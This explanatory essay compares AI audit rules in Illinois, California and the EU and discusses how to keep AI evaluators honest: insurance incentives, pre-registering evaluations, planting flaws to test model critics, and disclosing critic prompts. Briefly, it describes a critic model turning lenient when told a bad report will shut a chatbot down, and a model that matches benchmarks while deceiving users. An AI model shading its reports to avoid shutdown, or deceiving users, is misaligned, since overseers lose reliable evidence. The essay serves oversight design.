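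### What Illinois requires

Illinois is the first American state to make large AI developers undergo yearly outside audits. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), and the audits begin in 2028. The law, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires audits of companies with revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

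The company chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The act doesn't limit how many years in a row a company may use the same auditor, or stop the company from replacing a strict one. The auditor therefore has as much incentive to seek rehiring as it would under any other arrangement in which the client pays.

The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the act, including the safety framework that the company must write. The act lists the topics this framework must cover but lets the company define when a model becomes dangerous. Suppose a company decides that a model is dangerous only if it can guide a novice through every step of making a pathogen. An auditor could confirm that the company applied this test faithfully, even if a model that helped with half the steps would already be a serious risk.

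The act is strongest on access. The company must give auditors all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and it must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it. The company sends the same redacted copy to the state agency and the attorney general, so they may be unable to check whether the redactions were justified.

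A company that skips the audit or breaks its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty gives companies some reason to want a lenient auditor, but it may be too small to make them change a profitable product.

### What California requires

California passed two laws in September 2026, and neither requires AI companies to be audited. The first, *SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026), requires a state agency to develop criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organisations", which are auditors with proven skill in assessing AI risks. The company they assess may pay them at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. They must not depend on the company for their operations or management, and the company must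 not control their conclusions. Each year they must report to the state on their methods and on any changes in funding that affect their independence, but the law doesn't require them to publish their findings.

The second law creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, nobody may sell an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law without being on it. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that the law defines independence mostly through a list of forbidden ties:

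- An auditor can't have a financial or business interest that would be likely to impair its judgement, though a reasonable fee doesn't count as one.
- It can't audit work that it materially designed or carried out for the company.
- It can't assign someone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit as the company's employee in the previous 12 months.
- Its staff can't seek or accept a job at the company while they are working on the audit.

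An earlier version of the law would have made auditors wait 12 months after an audit before taking a job with the company. The final law bars them from negotiating a job with the company during the audit but lets them apply the day after it ends. An auditor may therefore still avoid offending people she hopes will hire her.

The report goes to the audited company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. The report must list anything within the audit's scope that the auditor didn't assess, and any important gaps in the auditor's access. This list would be very useful to the public if the company chose to release the report.

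### What the European code requires

The European Union's code is a voluntary way for companies to comply with part of the AI Act, according to the chairs who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter, in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. That chapter applies only to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, 2025).

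The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* requires companies that sign it to have independent external evaluators test their models. According to Kris Yotam's wiki page on the code, a company may skip outside testing if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't appoint a qualified evaluator.

The second exception shows that the company appoints the evaluator, and it could be easy to abuse. If a company offers only three days and a small fee, every qualified evaluator may decline. A regulator could prevent such abuse by asking to see the offers. The first exception depends partly on the two models having comparable benchmark scores, but a new model could match an old one's scores and still be more likely to deceive its users.

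The company describes the outside tests in a report it must submit before release, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

| | Is a review compulsory? | Who chooses the reviewer? | May the company pay? | Who gets the findings? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, for large developers from 2028 | The company | Yes, but not by result | The public and officials, with redactions |
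| California SB 813 | No | The law leaves this open | Yes, at market rates and not by result | The law requires no publication |
| California AB 1405 | No | The law leaves this open | Yes, if the fee is reasonable | The audited company |
| EU code | Yes for signatories, with two exceptions | The company | The exceptions don't address payment | The regulator, through the company's report |

These rules forbid the crudest conflicts of interest but still let companies pay their own evaluators. None of them creates a common fund or assigns evaluators at random.

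### Standards from the evaluators themselves

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations that includes METR and Transluce, has proposed a baseline standard for independence, access and transparency. If every evaluator refused work that fell below the baseline, a company couldn't avoid it by choosing a more lenient evaluator. But a single evaluator that accepted such work would undermine the standard, since the company needs only one.

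The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute proposes grading audits by "assurance level". The lowest level is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous verification that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Readers could then judge how much to trust a clean report without studying the auditor's contract.

Evaluators also gain from strict standards, which can create demand for their services and keep newcomers out. That is a reason to let others, such as academics and consumer groups, help write the standards.

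### Liability and insurance

At first, SB 813 would have given certified companies a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage. A later version weakened this to a presumption that the company had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut. Under the final law, an audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case, according to CalMatters.

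Letting courts examine how an auditor reached its conclusion probably helps independence, because a careful audit then protects the company better than a careless one. If any certificate would defeat a lawsuit, companies would look for the cheapest and easiest one, and certifiers would compete to supply it.

A careful audit may hurt the company being audited. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in litigation. The law firm advises companies to consider the role of legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers out of court. A company that fears a lawsuit has a reason to prefer vague findings and an auditor willing to write them.

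Insurance gives the inspector a financial stake in being right. After a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers, which grew into the first TÜV, a type of German inspection body. An inspector that also insures the boiler has to pay when it misses a fault. It also has a reason to avoid too many false alarms, because customers can switch to another insurer.

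Suppose an insurer covers an AI company for $1 billion, and a thorough evaluation would lead to repairs that cut the yearly chance of a claim from 2% to 1%. The evaluation would save the insurer an average of $10 million a year, so the insurer has a financial reason to pay for it. But if the possible harm is $100 billion, the insurer still loses only $1 billion and has no financial reason to care about the rest. Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge that the global scale of AI risks makes them harder to insure than car accidents, and they also want strong liability laws.

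### Publishing every result

A company that commissions several evaluations can publish only the most favourable one. Suppose a model has a serious flaw, and each of three independent evaluators has a 30% chance of missing it. The chance that at least one misses it is about 66%. In that case, the company could publish a genuine clean report from an honest outsider, provided nobody knew about the other two evaluations.

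Even where a company must publish its official audit, as in Illinois, it could still have several firms do private practice audits and then hire the most lenient. Medicine addresses a similar problem by having researchers register clinical trials before they begin, so that others can notice when results fail to appear. A public register of AI evaluations could list the evaluator, the model and the questions being tested before the results are known. Secret models could be listed under code names.

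### Planting flaws to test a model critic

A company can choose a lenient model critic as easily as a lenient auditor, so the critic needs to be tested too. Software engineers sometimes put known bugs into a program to see how many the testers find. This method, called error seeding, also works on a model critic.

Suppose a critic reads 1,000 answers from a medical chatbot. An outside tester has secretly planted one flaw in each of 20 answers. The critic reports 14 of the planted flaws and 35 others that doctors confirm are real.

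The critic caught 14 of the 20 planted flaws, or 70%. If it caught the same share of the natural flaws, there were 50, and it missed 15. But because 20 is a small sample, the critic's true detection rate for flaws like these could plausibly be from 46% to 88%, which puts the number of natural flaws between about 40 and 77. If the critic had found 140 of 200 planted flaws, the range for its detection rate would shrink to 63% to 76%.

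A larger sample doesn't help if natural flaws are harder to find than planted ones. The critic could score 14 out of 20 on the planted flaws and still catch only 35% of the natural ones, in which case there were 100 natural flaws and it missed 65.

The total can also hide a type of flaw that the critic consistently misses. For example, if 15 of the planted flaws were wrong doses and five were dangerous drug combinations, the critic might have found 14 of the wrong doses and none of the combinations. The tester should therefore report a score for each type of flaw, though the test still can't include types that nobody has thought of.

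The result shows that the critic can catch some flaws of the planted kinds, and that an answer it doesn't criticize may still be flawed. The result can be used to estimate the flaws nobody planted only if they resemble the planted ones, which the test can't establish. To help check this, the tester can include real mistakes that users reported after other critics had missed them. The tester should also replace the planted flaws regularly and keep them secret, because OpenAI's experience with CriticGPT suggests that a critic trained on planted bugs may neglect rarer kinds.

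The tester can also use planted flaws to check for leniency. They could give the critic the same 20 flaws twice, once with no context and once with a note that a bad report will shut the chatbot down. If the critic reports 14 flaws the first time and 8 the second, the note has probably made it more lenient, though the tester should repeat both runs to rule out chance. A regulator could similarly test human evaluators by giving them a model with a hidden flaw.

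### Counting false alarms

A critic that objects to every answer would find all 20 planted flaws, so the tester also has to measure false alarms. Suppose the critic being tested detects 70% of the planted flaws but also flags 8 of 100 other answers that doctors have judged to be sound. At the same rates, if 5% of 10,000 answers are flawed, it would report 350 real flaws and raise 760 false alarms, so fewer than a third of its reports would be right.

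Someone should reread the 8 flagged answers before counting them as false alarms. CriticGPT found serious problems in some answers that contractors had rated flawless, so an apparent false alarm may be a flaw that the doctors missed.

### Disclosing the prompt and the reward

Test scores apply only to the critic as the tester ran it. The prompt and settings can greatly change how many flaws a critic reports, so a published flaw count is hard to interpret unless the deployer also discloses:

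- the critic's exact prompt, including anything it reveals about the author or the consequences
- the model and version, and whether it comes from the same family as the system it checks
- what its training rewarded, and who or what supplied the reward
- the threshold for reporting a flaw, and the number of runs

Each item lets readers look for a particular bias. For example, a critic rewarded in training for winning debates is likely to raise baseless objections, while one rewarded only when the revised answer was correct may approve answers too readily.

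A deployer may reasonably object that publishing the prompt would help people write flawed answers that get past the critic. In that case, the deployer could publish a description of the prompt and give the exact wording only to an outside evaluator. The evaluator could also keep the planted flaws private and publish only a description of them, because they are useless as a test once the deployer can train on them.

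Disclosure doesn't prevent a deployer from running the critic many times and publishing only the lowest count, just as a company can publish only its best leaderboard score. An outside operator could fix the version, prompt and number of runs in advance, then report every count. The deployer could then no longer choose which result to publish, but an outside operator using the same model would still have the same blind spots.

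### Cost, expertise and security

According to an analysis by the California Legislature, opponents of an earlier version of AB 1405, including the California Chamber of Commerce, argued that the state was imposing audits before it had proper standards or enough qualified auditors. The final law does not require companies to buy audits. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described an earlier form of the register as preparation in case later laws require audits. Setting up the register first is sensible, though it may do little until companies have to use the auditors on it.

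Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies, since even the proposed $50 million contribution is 0.05% of the capital spending on which it is based. A small developer could hardly afford an investigation that requires $400,000 of computing. Illinois deals with this by exempting smaller companies from audits, though they can still release harmful products. Planted flaws and disclosed prompts would cost a small company much less than such an investigation.

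Scarce expertise is a more serious problem, because many of the people who understand the most advanced models learned about them at the companies that make them. Every rule against conflicts of interest shrinks the pool further. A 12-month wait seems a fair compromise for former employees, but it doesn't address any company stock they still own. If only three evaluators qualify, assigning them by lottery will do little to stop each one from becoming familiar with every company.

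Companies also have good reason to worry about security, since a stolen model could be copied or misused. Illinois lets them keep auditors on the premises and restrict note-taking and copying. Limits on what auditors can take away are usually easier to justify than limits on what they can see. But an auditor who has to remember hundreds of documents without notes will miss contradictions between them. Koivula and Tlaie suggest secure computing environments and methods for analysing encrypted data. A simpler option is to let auditors take notes on a company computer that never leaves the building.

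### Captured referees and alarmist critics

A fund or regulator can come to serve the companies it oversees. This could do more damage than one lenient auditor, because a weak standard lowers the quality of every audit. SB 813 tells the state agency to set up working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The engineers probably know the most about what auditors could check, but their employers may be subject to the resulting standards. The agency will need its own experts to tell practical advice from self-interest. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of the bill would have created a dedicated state commission to write the standards. Such a commission might have built up this expertise more easily.

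Funding from outside AI companies can also create a bias, toward overstating danger. A charity that worries about AI disasters may prefer to renew grants for evaluators who find alarming behavior, and a safety institute may get a larger budget after an alarming report. An evaluator who depends on this funding has reason to describe three odd answers in a thousand as a worrying pattern. A neutral fund would create the same incentive if it paid for each flaw found.

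The Gujarat experiment suggests a better rule. Auditors earned a bonus when their readings matched the backchecks, whether those readings were high or low. An AI fund could pay evaluators a flat fee plus a bonus, and occasionally give them a model whose flaws it already knew. Evaluators would lose part of the bonus for missing those flaws or reporting ones that weren't there.
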